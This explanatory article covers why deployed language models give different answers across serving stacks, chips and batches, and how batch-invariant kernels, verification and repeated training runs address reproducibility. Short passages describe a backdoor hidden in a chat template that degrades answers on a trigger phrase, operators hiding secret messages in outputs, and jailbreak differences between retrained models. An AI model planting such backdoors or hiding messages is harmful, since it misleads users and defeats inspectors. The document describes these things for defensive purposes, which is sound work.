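# Putting machine-learning models into production: reproducibility, auditability and the risks in dependencies and toolchains

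## What stands between a trained model and a working product?

Training a machine-learning model produces a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers store in one or more files. To answer a typed question, other software has to load the weights, turn the question into numbers, do the model's arithmetic on a chip and turn the result back into text. Engineers call setting this up deployment, or putting a model into production. The stack is everything that runs beneath and around the weights. Much of it consists of dependencies, which are pieces of software that outsiders wrote and the system needs to run.

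In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of ready-made packages. This was a rough estimate by engineers at Google, not a measurement. They also argued that learning mixes all of a system's inputs together, so nobody can adjust one in isolation, a rule they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were describing training, where a new data source or setting produces a different model. Researchers have since found a similar problem in finished models whose weights haven't changed.

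### A hospital and its referral letters

Suppose a hospital receives several hundred referral letters a day and wants software to sort them into urgent, soon and routine. It picks an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download. Staff run the model on 2,000 old letters that consultants have already sorted, find that it agrees with the consultants on 95% of them, and accept it. The hospital now has a validated model, meaning one that someone has tested and accepted for a stated use in a stated configuration. The configuration is easy to forget, but the test covered the weights together with every other layer of the stack as it stood that week.

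The weights file, at the top, stores the model's numbers in a particular format, which software can convert to another on loading. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with the same prompts on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the prompts gave different outputs in the two formats. Outputs counted as different if they diverged anywhere in the text, and a one-word label has far fewer chances to diverge than a page of prose.

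Next, the tokenizer cuts a letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer. It may also add special tokens, such as one that marks the beginning of the text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models through five serving programs and a reference implementation, using the same weights, prompts and chip. One program, Ollama, put a beginning-of-text token in front of prompts that the researchers had already formatted in full. When they removed this token, the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 8.34 percentage points.

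A chat template is a short program that arranges instructions and messages into the single sequence of tokens a model processes, with markers to show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's widely used Transformers library, gives an example of two models that need different markers even though they were built on the same base model. The guide warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the model's own turn, the model may continue the doctor's letter instead of classifying it.

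The model's arithmetic ends in a score for every token it could produce next, and the sampling settings govern how the software picks one. The main setting is the temperature, T, which turns scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If "urgent" scores 2, "soon" scores 1 and there are no other tokens to choose from, a temperature of 1 gives "urgent" a 73% chance and a temperature of 0.5 gives it 88%. The hospital chooses a temperature of zero, at which the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Other settings still apply, including the repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Ollama applied a penalty of 1.1 by default. When Pape and colleagues switched it off, one reasoning model's GSM8K score rose by 11.67 points. Many programs count tokens in the prompt as well as the answer, so a doctor who writes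 "urgent" in the letter can lower the score of that very label, unless the instructions already contain all the labels.

Python packages sit below the settings. PyTorch, for example, supplies the basic arithmetic, and some packages also handle the prompt. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, wrapped one copy of a model in two layers of software. With only the inner layer, the scores matched the bare model's exactly. Adding the outer layer, the popular package LangChain, changed a small Llama model's scores by 0.049 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it handled prompts differently.

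The serving program takes in letters over the network, groups them into batches, manages memory and sends back answers. Pape and colleagues counted 200 such programs in January 2026, including services that companies run for their customers. The largest gap they found between programs was 16.6 points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.47% of the GSM8K problems on the reference implementation and 61.87% on Ollama. The extra token and the repetition penalty explain much of this, and a careful engineer can correct both. The remaining differences are harder to remove. Most of the programs store and reuse their work on text that many requests share, such as the hospital's standing instructions. Turning this feature off in Ollama changed the same model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions, on a set of 198 science questions. No such optimisation consistently helped or hurt.

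This layer also changes quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 developers merged 1,918 code changes into vLLM, the most widely used open-source serving program.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is part of the toolchain, the set of programs that build, convert, test and package a system. Compilers for machine learning also rearrange the model's operations, for instance by fusing two into one to reduce memory access, and the fused version may round at a different point. The compiler's output runs as kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. An operation usually has several kernels, each fastest for a different size of input. Masoudian and colleagues found that vLLM matched the reference almost exactly for two of their three models, but for the third its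 scores differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures. They attribute the difference to vLLM's kernels, having ruled out the more obvious causes, but did not test this by swapping the kernels.

The driver sends the kernels to the chip. On some chips it also performs the last step of translation, so a routine operating-system update can change the instructions that run. The chip comes last. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. The outputs varied across settings in 16-bit arithmetic but hardly at all in 32-bit.

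### How rounding changes a sum

That last result points to why differences remain when prompts and settings match. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which uses a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. They round off any digits that don't fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with decimals limited to three significant digits. 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can only store 1250.

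It follows that the order of addition matters. Take a = 1230, b = 4 and c = 4, again with three digits:

- (a + b) + c: 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding 4 again gives 1230 again.
- a + (b + c): 4 + 4 = 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic but can differ in floating-point arithmetic, which is non-associative. Using three digits is also realistic, since BF16 keeps eight binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits.

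Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. The kernel sets the order of the additions, and the choice of kernel depends on the serving program, the compiler, the batch and the chip. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that changing the order usually affects only the last digit and leaves the highest-scoring token the same, but a tiny error can reverse two tokens that are nearly level. Suppose the score for "soon" is 1230, and the score for "urgent" is the sum above. In one order the sum comes to 1240 and "urgent" wins, but in the other it comes to 1230 and the result depends on a tie-breaking rule. Pape and colleagues found that PyTorch picks the token with the lower ID number, while in a serving program called LMDeploy the choice depends on which token its parallel threads deliver. The same sensitivity means that a single server can give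 different answers to the same question at busy and quiet times of day.

### Three degrees of sameness

When someone claims that a running system is "the same" as the tested one, the claim can have three meanings.

Bitwise equality means that two runs give the same numbers, bit for bit. Decision equality means that the numbers may differ but the final answer does not, so the letter still goes into the urgent pile. Statistical equivalence means that two systems may disagree on individual letters but perform equally well on average, within a margin stated in advance.

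Bitwise equality guarantees decision equality, and decision equality on a set of test letters guarantees the same score on that set. The reverse is not true in either case. If 50 of the hospital's 2,000 test letters go from right to wrong after an upgrade and another 50 go from wrong to right, the score is still 95%, but 100 letters have a new label. In the experiments of Pape and colleagues, the share of answers that changed was often larger than the change in the score. In their worst case, Ollama and the reference implementation gave different answers to more than 360 of 1,319 mathematics problems (27%), while their scores differed by 16.6 points.

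Standard statistics can hide this. Masoudian and colleagues compare serving programs with McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the two kinds of flip are out of balance. The test is designed to detect whether one system is better. With fifty flips in each direction at the hospital, it would find no difference, even though patients' letters had moved from urgent to routine.

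Each degree also has drawbacks. A computer can check bitwise equality quickly and without medical judgement, but a new chip or kernel will often break it without harming any patient. Decision equality is closer to what the hospital cares about, but a check on 2,000 letters doesn't guarantee the same decision on the next one. Statistical equivalence tolerates harmless changes, but it requires many letters with trustworthy labels and a margin that the doctors are willing to defend. For a rare class such as urgent cancer referrals, there may not be enough letters.

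### Honest faults, malicious faults and changes nobody recorded

In their survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) trace security problems either to defects in the system or to attacks from outside. Faults that affect validated models can be divided the same way into honest faults, which are mistakes such as the unwanted token at the start of the prompt, and malicious faults, which somebody introduced on purpose.

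Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that deliberate tampering can look identical to an accidental bug. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he described a compiler altered so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and each new compiler built from the clean source would still contain them. Thompson remarked that people would call the wrong translation a bug if it were accidental. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects users from a toolchain they did not build, and that tampering is harder to find at lower layers.

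Thompson's password is an example of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Tests that don't include the trigger will miss the backdoor. An attacker can also add one without access to the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in the chat template by adding fewer than ten lines. When questions contained the trigger phrase, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average across the models they tested. They measured no loss without the phrase. The hospital's 2,000 letters would not have exposed this backdoor unless one of them contained the phrase.

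A validated system can go wrong without a defect or an attacker. Version 0.8.0 of vLLM, released in March 2025, began applying the sampling settings recommended by a model's publisher by default. Earlier versions applied them only if the user asked. The same release changed the default random seed, switched most users to a new internal engine, and moved to newer versions of PyTorch and of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Suppose the hospital had set the temperature to zero and left the other settings at their defaults. If the publisher's recommended settings include a repetition penalty, the upgrade would turn it on.

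vLLM's developers listed all of this in their release notes. The record that would be missing is the hospital's own, a line stating that the configuration is no longer the one it tested. Nor could the staff simply have refused the upgrade on principle, since it also brought security fixes for two dependencies. Engineers can hold a dependency at one exact version, a practice called pinning, and then the known holes stay open as well.

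Researchers keep poor records too. Pape and colleagues looked at 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran open-weight models on their own machines and shared no code. Only 36% named the software that ran the model.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures help to detect changes to a file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single bit gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given one. To sign a file, the publisher combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed exactly this file. A valid signature shows that the signer approved the file, but not that the file is safe.

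Both tools cover only the files that someone runs them on, so a hash of the weights would have matched before and after the vLLM upgrade. Both also need a trustworthy original to compare against, and for open-weight models there often isn't one. Publishers typically release weights at full precision, as Fogel and colleagues point out, and volunteers convert them into the compact files that most people run, which also contain the chat template. If the hospital downloads one of those files, the original publisher has no hash for it, and a valid signature would show only which volunteer had made it.

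## Why does the same model answer the same question differently?

Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change a server's answer to the same question, even at a temperature of zero. But rounding doesn't explain why the order would change when the weights, the program and the chip stay the same.

### The usual explanation

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with a hundred or more cores that work in parallel. The usual explanation for the varying answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote that thread scheduling determines the order.

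Some kernels can return different results for identical inputs because they use an instruction called an atomic add, which lets many cores add to the same number without waiting for each other. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not in what order. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran matrix multiplications with atomic adds 50 times each on identical inputs. In 15 of 18 combinations of GPU and matrix shape, they got 50 different results.

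Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines essay, argues that this does not happen when a language model answers a question. His test multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, and every result is bit-for-bit identical to the first. The computation that takes a model from a prompt to the next token's scores typically contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough sums to keep every core busy without splitting any of them, and when several cores share a sum, the kernel combines their parts in a fixed order.

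Later work supports him. Gond, Kamath and colleagues also state in *LLM-42* (2026) that the kernels in this computation don't use atomic adds. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library give repeatable outputs without a special mode if no atomic operations run and whoever repeats the computation has the right information about the original run.

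That information has to cover the other requests processed at the same time, as well as the user's own question. Serving programs work in batches because reading the weights from memory once for thirty letters is much faster than reading them thirty times. The hospital's server would give the same answers if it received the same set of letters at exactly the same moments, but in practice a letter might be processed with thirty others at nine in the morning and alone at night. Kernels split up their work differently for large and small batches, so the order in which they add numbers changes with the traffic.

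Thinking Machines demonstrates this with a matrix of 2,048 rows. Multiplying the first row on its own gives a different result from the first row of the full multiplication, although mathematically the other rows have no effect on it. The largest difference was 1,669. The example exaggerates the problem, since it adds up thousands of products as large as a million that mostly cancel out. Each of the two calculations gives the same result every time, but the kernel lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. According to the essay, servers running on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

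### Taking the batch out of the arithmetic

Only three operations in a typical language model add up long lists of numbers, so only these three need new kernels.

Normalisation is the simplest. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, x, and rescales the list so that its numbers stay in a reasonable range:

y(i) = w(i) · x(i) / √((x(1)² + … + x(d)²) / d)

Here w is a list of learned weights. The kernel can give each token to one core, which adds up the squares from start to finish. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn, and the order within each sum stays the same. If there are fewer tokens than cores, an engineer who wants speed would split each sum among several cores, which changes the order. The batch-invariant version leaves the spare cores idle instead. This loses little time, because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

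In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the grid of output numbers into tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, in tiles of 128 by 128, keeps only 64 cores busy. To use more cores, fast kernels split each sum into parts that different cores compute (split-K). They may also switch to a different instruction on the chip's tensor cores, special units for multiplying matrices, and that instruction may add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines compiled a single configuration and used it for every batch size, which ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's library, cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues found a much larger gap with matrices from Llama 3.1 8B, where the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527 trillion. They point out that the kernel doesn't use several features of newer chips, so part of the gap comes from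 missing engineering work.

Attention is the hardest operation to make consistent. It lets each token draw on earlier tokens through a weighted sum. The server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs only four blocks. The terms of the sum are then grouped differently, which changes the rounding. The kernel can avoid this by writing the new tokens into the cache first and then processing everything in one series of blocks.

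A second difficulty appears when the model is writing its answer one token at a time. Each request then has one new token and perhaps thousands of old ones, so the kernel has to split the sum among cores to be fast. Normally it divides the tokens evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the chip busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, so the number of pieces depends on the load. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, which splits the same 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232 at any load.

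To test the kernels, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba, generating 1,000 tokens each time at a temperature of zero. With ordinary kernels it got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

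The company measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with a smaller Qwen3 model on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM.

vLLM has since added a mode of its own. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the program's documentation, describes the feature as a beta version that users have to switch on. It runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and on some AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists the models on which developers have checked it. It also covers temperatures above zero, if the user sets a random seed.

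### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

How often rounding changes an answer depends on how often the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between these scores for 2.6 million points in the output of three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. A gap of 4 makes the first token about 55 times as probable as the second. But at about 1% of points the gap was below 0.1, making the first token at most about 10% more probable than the second. Moving an ordinary 16-bit computation to a different type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.06, enough to reverse the order of the two tokens at some of these points.

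Length then multiplies the risk. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in a thousand, a two-token label has a 0.2% chance of changing and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. The hospital's one-word labels are fairly safe, but they would be less safe if the hospital switched to a model that reasons at length before giving the label. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often answers would differ between GPUs, estimating p from the gaps and the rounding errors. The median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate, which is close given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

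Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with mixed traffic. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched in full. In most of the pairs that diverged, almost no tokens matched after the first mismatch.

Rounding also matters above a temperature of zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated each of their measurements 50 times on four models and four types of chip, with different neighbouring requests each time. The probabilities changed noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. The reason is mathematical. With two candidate tokens and a gap g between their scores, the first has probability

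p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

A small change in g changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The effect was similar in size across all the models and chips, including one from Huawei. Fu and colleagues conclude that if one model's scores are less stable than another's, the likely causes are longer answers or more close calls, rather than larger rounding errors.

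### When the chip changes too

Even with batch-invariant kernels, the hospital's model may answer differently after the hospital replaces its GPUs. The software may use different kernels on the new chips, and each generation of tensor cores rounds in its own undocumented way.

Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect in 12 settings, using two types of Nvidia GPU (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The number of GPUs also affects the order of addition, because each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts are then added together. They report that the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9% on one of their tests, AIME'24, a set of 30 difficult problems from a mathematics competition.

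That figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst settings was larger. In the six settings that used only A100s, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, it solved 13 in each of them. Two models that answer without long reasoning varied much less, with standard deviations below two percentage points.

Most of the variation in the first test came from using only 30 problems and one answer to each, so it does not show that some settings make the model better at mathematics. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged the results, the same six settings scored between 54.2% and 55.2%.

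Fu and colleagues found that larger batches made token probabilities less stable, while Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams measured different things. Fu's team kept the GPU the same and changed the neighbouring requests, while Yuan's team compared types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size. Neither result justifies treating small batches as a safeguard.

The simplest remedy is to use 32-bit numbers throughout, which have 24 significant binary digits compared with eight in BF16. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles both memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them, so all the arithmetic is done in 32 bits. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and in their test on 500 mathematics problems, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged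 between settings.

LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't control the order of addition. Cooper and colleagues used it to run seven test multiplications on three Nvidia GPUs of different designs, an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. No level of precision stops flips entirely. The number of close calls that a rounding error can change shrinks in proportion to the error, so making the error ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer.

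Cooper's team therefore built ReproFuse, a set of kernels that perform the same additions in the same order on every GPU. It follows four rules, and the team tested each by breaking it:

- Use only the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, which round according to a published standard (IEEE 754). When the team used tensor cores instead, none of nine test cases matched across the three GPUs.
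- Never let the software tune itself. Autotuning programs time several versions of a kernel on the local chip and keep the fastest. The same search picked the same version on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes.
- When cores share a sum, cut it into the same pieces on every chip and add the pieces in a fixed order. This was slightly faster than using atomic adds.
- Never let the batch size affect how the kernel cuts up a sum. This holds for batches of up to 64. With cuBLAS, the result for a request changed at 11 of the 12 batch sizes tested, on every shape and GPU.

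With all four rules applied, the seven test multiplications gave the same bits on all three GPUs. The team then ran three models on four sets of questions. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31% and 100% of the questions in each set. With LayerCast, that share never exceeded 0.51%. With ReproFuse, it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and in the twelfth, one of 1,319 questions differed.

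The attention kernel on the H100 caused that one difference. ReproFuse covers matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation, but not attention, normalisation or the code that picks the next token. A request's result can also change when its batch grows from 64 to 65, because the larger batch uses a different configuration. All the tests used one Nvidia GPU at a time, so behaviour on several GPUs together or on other makers' chips is untested.

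ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits and converts them inside the kernel. It doesn't use the tensor cores, so its multiplications still took 2.4 times as long as they would have on tensor cores when the model was generating text, and 5.6 times as long when it was processing the prompt.

In the same experiments, some outputs differed because of the date, not the hardware. The chat template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date into the model's instructions, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received one date and some the next. In the worst case, 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs, in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences. Cooper and colleagues used a fixed date for all their reported results. The hospital could have the same problem on a single server if it ran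 a test on Monday and repeated it on Tuesday. It should check whether the token numbers that go into the model match before it investigates the chip.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down everybody's requests, including those that don't need a repeatable answer. In their tests, SGLang, another widely used serving program, produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests running. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. In larger jobs with no live users waiting, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode.

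Their system, LLM-42, uses the fast kernels and then checks the result. It works in four steps:

1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it with other requests, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch it has at the time.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so this second pass is repeatable.
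4. If the two passes agree, it releases the tokens to the user. If they don't, it keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next one from the second pass, throws away the rest and carries on from there.

The server also replaces the KV cache entries from the fast pass with those from the check, since small errors left in the cache could affect later tokens. Checking is much faster than generating, because the model can process tokens it already has in parallel. More than half of the requests passed every check. Longer stretches between checks waste more work when a check fails. The server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

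In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, only slightly fewer than normal. When 12 requests arrived per second and 2% of them were marked as needing a repeatable answer, the median response took 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 on the ordinary server and 4.64 in SGLang's deterministic mode. The advantage disappears if every request needs checking and the load is light. The prototype also can't reuse its work on text that many requests share, such as the hospital's standing instructions, and it guarantees repeatable answers only on one type of GPU.

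Another approach is to control the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) adds dummy entries so that the batch always has a repeatable shape, which again keeps most of the fast kernels in use. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape, and in its tests on batches of four, it slowed vLLM by 5.4% to 6.9% on average. vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time.

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving program's choice between them depends on the batch (Xin, Feng and colleagues, *Detent*, 2026). Detent analyses the code that makes this choice, finds the few values through which the batch affects it, and fixes them before the server starts. For attention in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, fixing three values was enough.

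On two large models, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary programs, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The highest ratios come from overloaded servers, where the queue kept growing. In two comparisons at loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. Xin and colleagues also adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and found it slower than Detent for live traffic, even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers. For processing long documents in bulk, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster than Detent when no more than a fifth of requests needed repeatable answers.

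Detent's speed depends on predicting the traffic. In the worst case, long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings chosen for short chats as with settings chosen for long documents. The fixed settings also apply to only one model on one set of hardware. If the hospital retunes them after its traffic changes, the new answers may not exactly match the old ones.

### When is exact repetition worth the price?

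Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 problems of GSM8K through ordinary SGLang at three levels of load. The text of one model's solutions changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet the model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone measuring the model's accuracy can ignore this variation.

Statistical equivalence is therefore enough for choosing between models or reporting an average score if the test is large. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to each question and reporting the mean with error bars. If researchers can do only one run at a temperature of zero, they advise using 32-bit arithmetic.

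Exact repetition matters when the question is about a single answer or a small change. Suppose the hospital upgrades its serving program, repeats its test of 2,000 letters and finds that 12 labels have changed. On an ordinary server, some of the 12 might have changed without the upgrade, and staff can't tell which. If both versions are batch-invariant and everything else is the same, the upgrade caused all 12. Developers also need exact repetition when they look for bugs, and anyone investigating a complaint must be able to reproduce the label that the patient's letter received. It matters in reinforcement learning too, where training can fail if the program that generates answers and the program that learns from them round numbers differently.

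Outside inspectors have another reason to want exact matches, because an operator can hide things within any tolerance they allow. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* gives secret messages in the output and unreported changes to the software as examples. It also describes a way to replay answers exactly without slowing down the server. The operator records enough about the original run for the inspector to recompute it later in software that imitates the GPU. The extra work is then limited to keeping records and recomputing the few answers that somebody chooses to check.

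A repeatable answer can still be wrong. If the model finds "urgent" and "soon" almost equally likely for a letter, a batch-invariant server will give the letter the same label every time. The token probabilities show how close the decision was, which the label alone does not. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding. The hospital could store the probabilities of the top two labels for each letter and have a doctor read the letters whose labels are nearly tied.

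## Can a training run be repeated?

Suppose the hospital pays a contractor to fine-tune its model (train it further) on 20,000 letters that consultants have sorted. If the hospital later wants to check that the contractor used those letters and nothing else, the obvious method is to run the training again and compare the weights.

Training starts from a set of weights, which are random if the model is new. The software takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error (the loss), and works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The results form the gradient, g, and the software moves every weight a small distance against it:

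w(new) = w(old) − η · g

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step, and a run may take many thousands of steps. A rounding error on a server can spoil one answer, but a rounding error in training enters the weights that every later step starts from.

### What would have to match

To get the same weights twice, engineers have to fix at least six things:

- The data and its order. Several processes often prepare the data in parallel, and the order can change with whichever finishes first, even if the shuffling is fixed.
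- The random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. These include a new model's starting weights, the shuffling of the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.
- The code and the package versions.
- The number of chips, which usually divide each batch between them.
- The kernels. Autotuning can pick different ones in two runs on the same machine.
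- The order of addition inside each kernel. Unlike answering questions, training commonly involves atomic adds. Thinking Machines gives the gradient computation in FlashAttention, a popular attention kernel, as the main example in language models. One version avoids them at the price of 40% more arithmetic.

Developers can easily record seeds and version numbers, but the autotuner's choices, the order in which data arrived and the order of the atomic adds are normally lost when the program ends. Hardware details are also easy to get wrong. The records behind *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a fine-tuning study, are unusually thorough. For each of 437 entries, they list the GPU, the driver, the software versions, the exact code and a fingerprint of the installed packages. Even so, the driver varied between machines, and one run used a 48 GB card that reported the name of the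 intended GPU.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six image-recognition networks 2,304 times on one machine, in groups of 16 runs with identical settings. With all seeds fixed, one group of runs of the largest network scored between 77.3% and 80.2%. Without fixed seeds, the widest gap for that network was 2.8 points, so fixing the seeds did not narrow the gap. For the smallest network, fixing the seeds cut the widest gap from 10.8 points to 0.1.

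Accuracy on individual classes varied more. In the group with fixed seeds, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, or from 8 to 19 of the 21 test pictures. Camels were the most extreme of the 100 classes, so this range is not typical.

Differences in overall accuracy between training runs of the same network can reverse a comparison between two networks. ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and a smaller network, ResNet38, averaged 90.3%. Someone who trained each of them once could have got 90.4% and 91.4%, and wrongly chosen ResNet38. In a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% of 901 researchers and practitioners did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware alone could cause any variation between runs.

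Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, separated the effect of the seeds from that of the tooling, meaning the software and the chip. They trained networks with only the seeds varying, with only the tooling free to vary, and with both. In their largest test, ResNet-50 averaged 76.6% accuracy in all three conditions, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. Yet two runs with the same seeds and tooling free to vary classified 14.68% of the pictures differently on average, close to the 14.89% for runs with different seeds on deterministic tooling.

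Results varied most from run to run for rare groups. On celebrity portraits, the rate at which the model missed a label varied 4.6 times as much for men as it did overall, and men with that label made up only 0.8% of the training data. At the hospital, urgent cancer referrals would be the rare group.

In another experiment, Zhuang's team put all 50,000 training pictures into a single batch on a Google TPU, a chip designed to give repeatable results. Shuffling the pictures should then not matter mathematically, because the gradient is a sum over all of them. But shuffling changed the order of addition, which was enough to make the trained models differ.

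Training amplifies small numerical differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that short runs differing only by a slight change to one starting weight produced models that disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also uses this amplification to explain why rounding can matter as much as a new set of starting weights.

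*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss of small language models varied across five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the standard deviation with both would have been about 0.0105. Estimates from five runs are rough, but these are consistent with Zhuang's finding that one source of noise causes most of the variation.

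Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on a language model in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They repeated the training of a published billion-weight model twice, using its original code, data and seed and starting from bit-for-bit identical weights. They then gave all the models the same safety training and compared how often each refused each of about 3,200 prompts. Refusal rates correlated at 0.98 between two copies of one pretrained model given the safety training in different orders, and at 0.81 between models pretrained with different seeds. The reruns' correlations with the original, and with each other, were barely higher than 0.81. Since the two reruns used the same hardware and software, nondeterministic arithmetic on the GPUs was enough to make them differ almost as much as models pretrained with different seeds.

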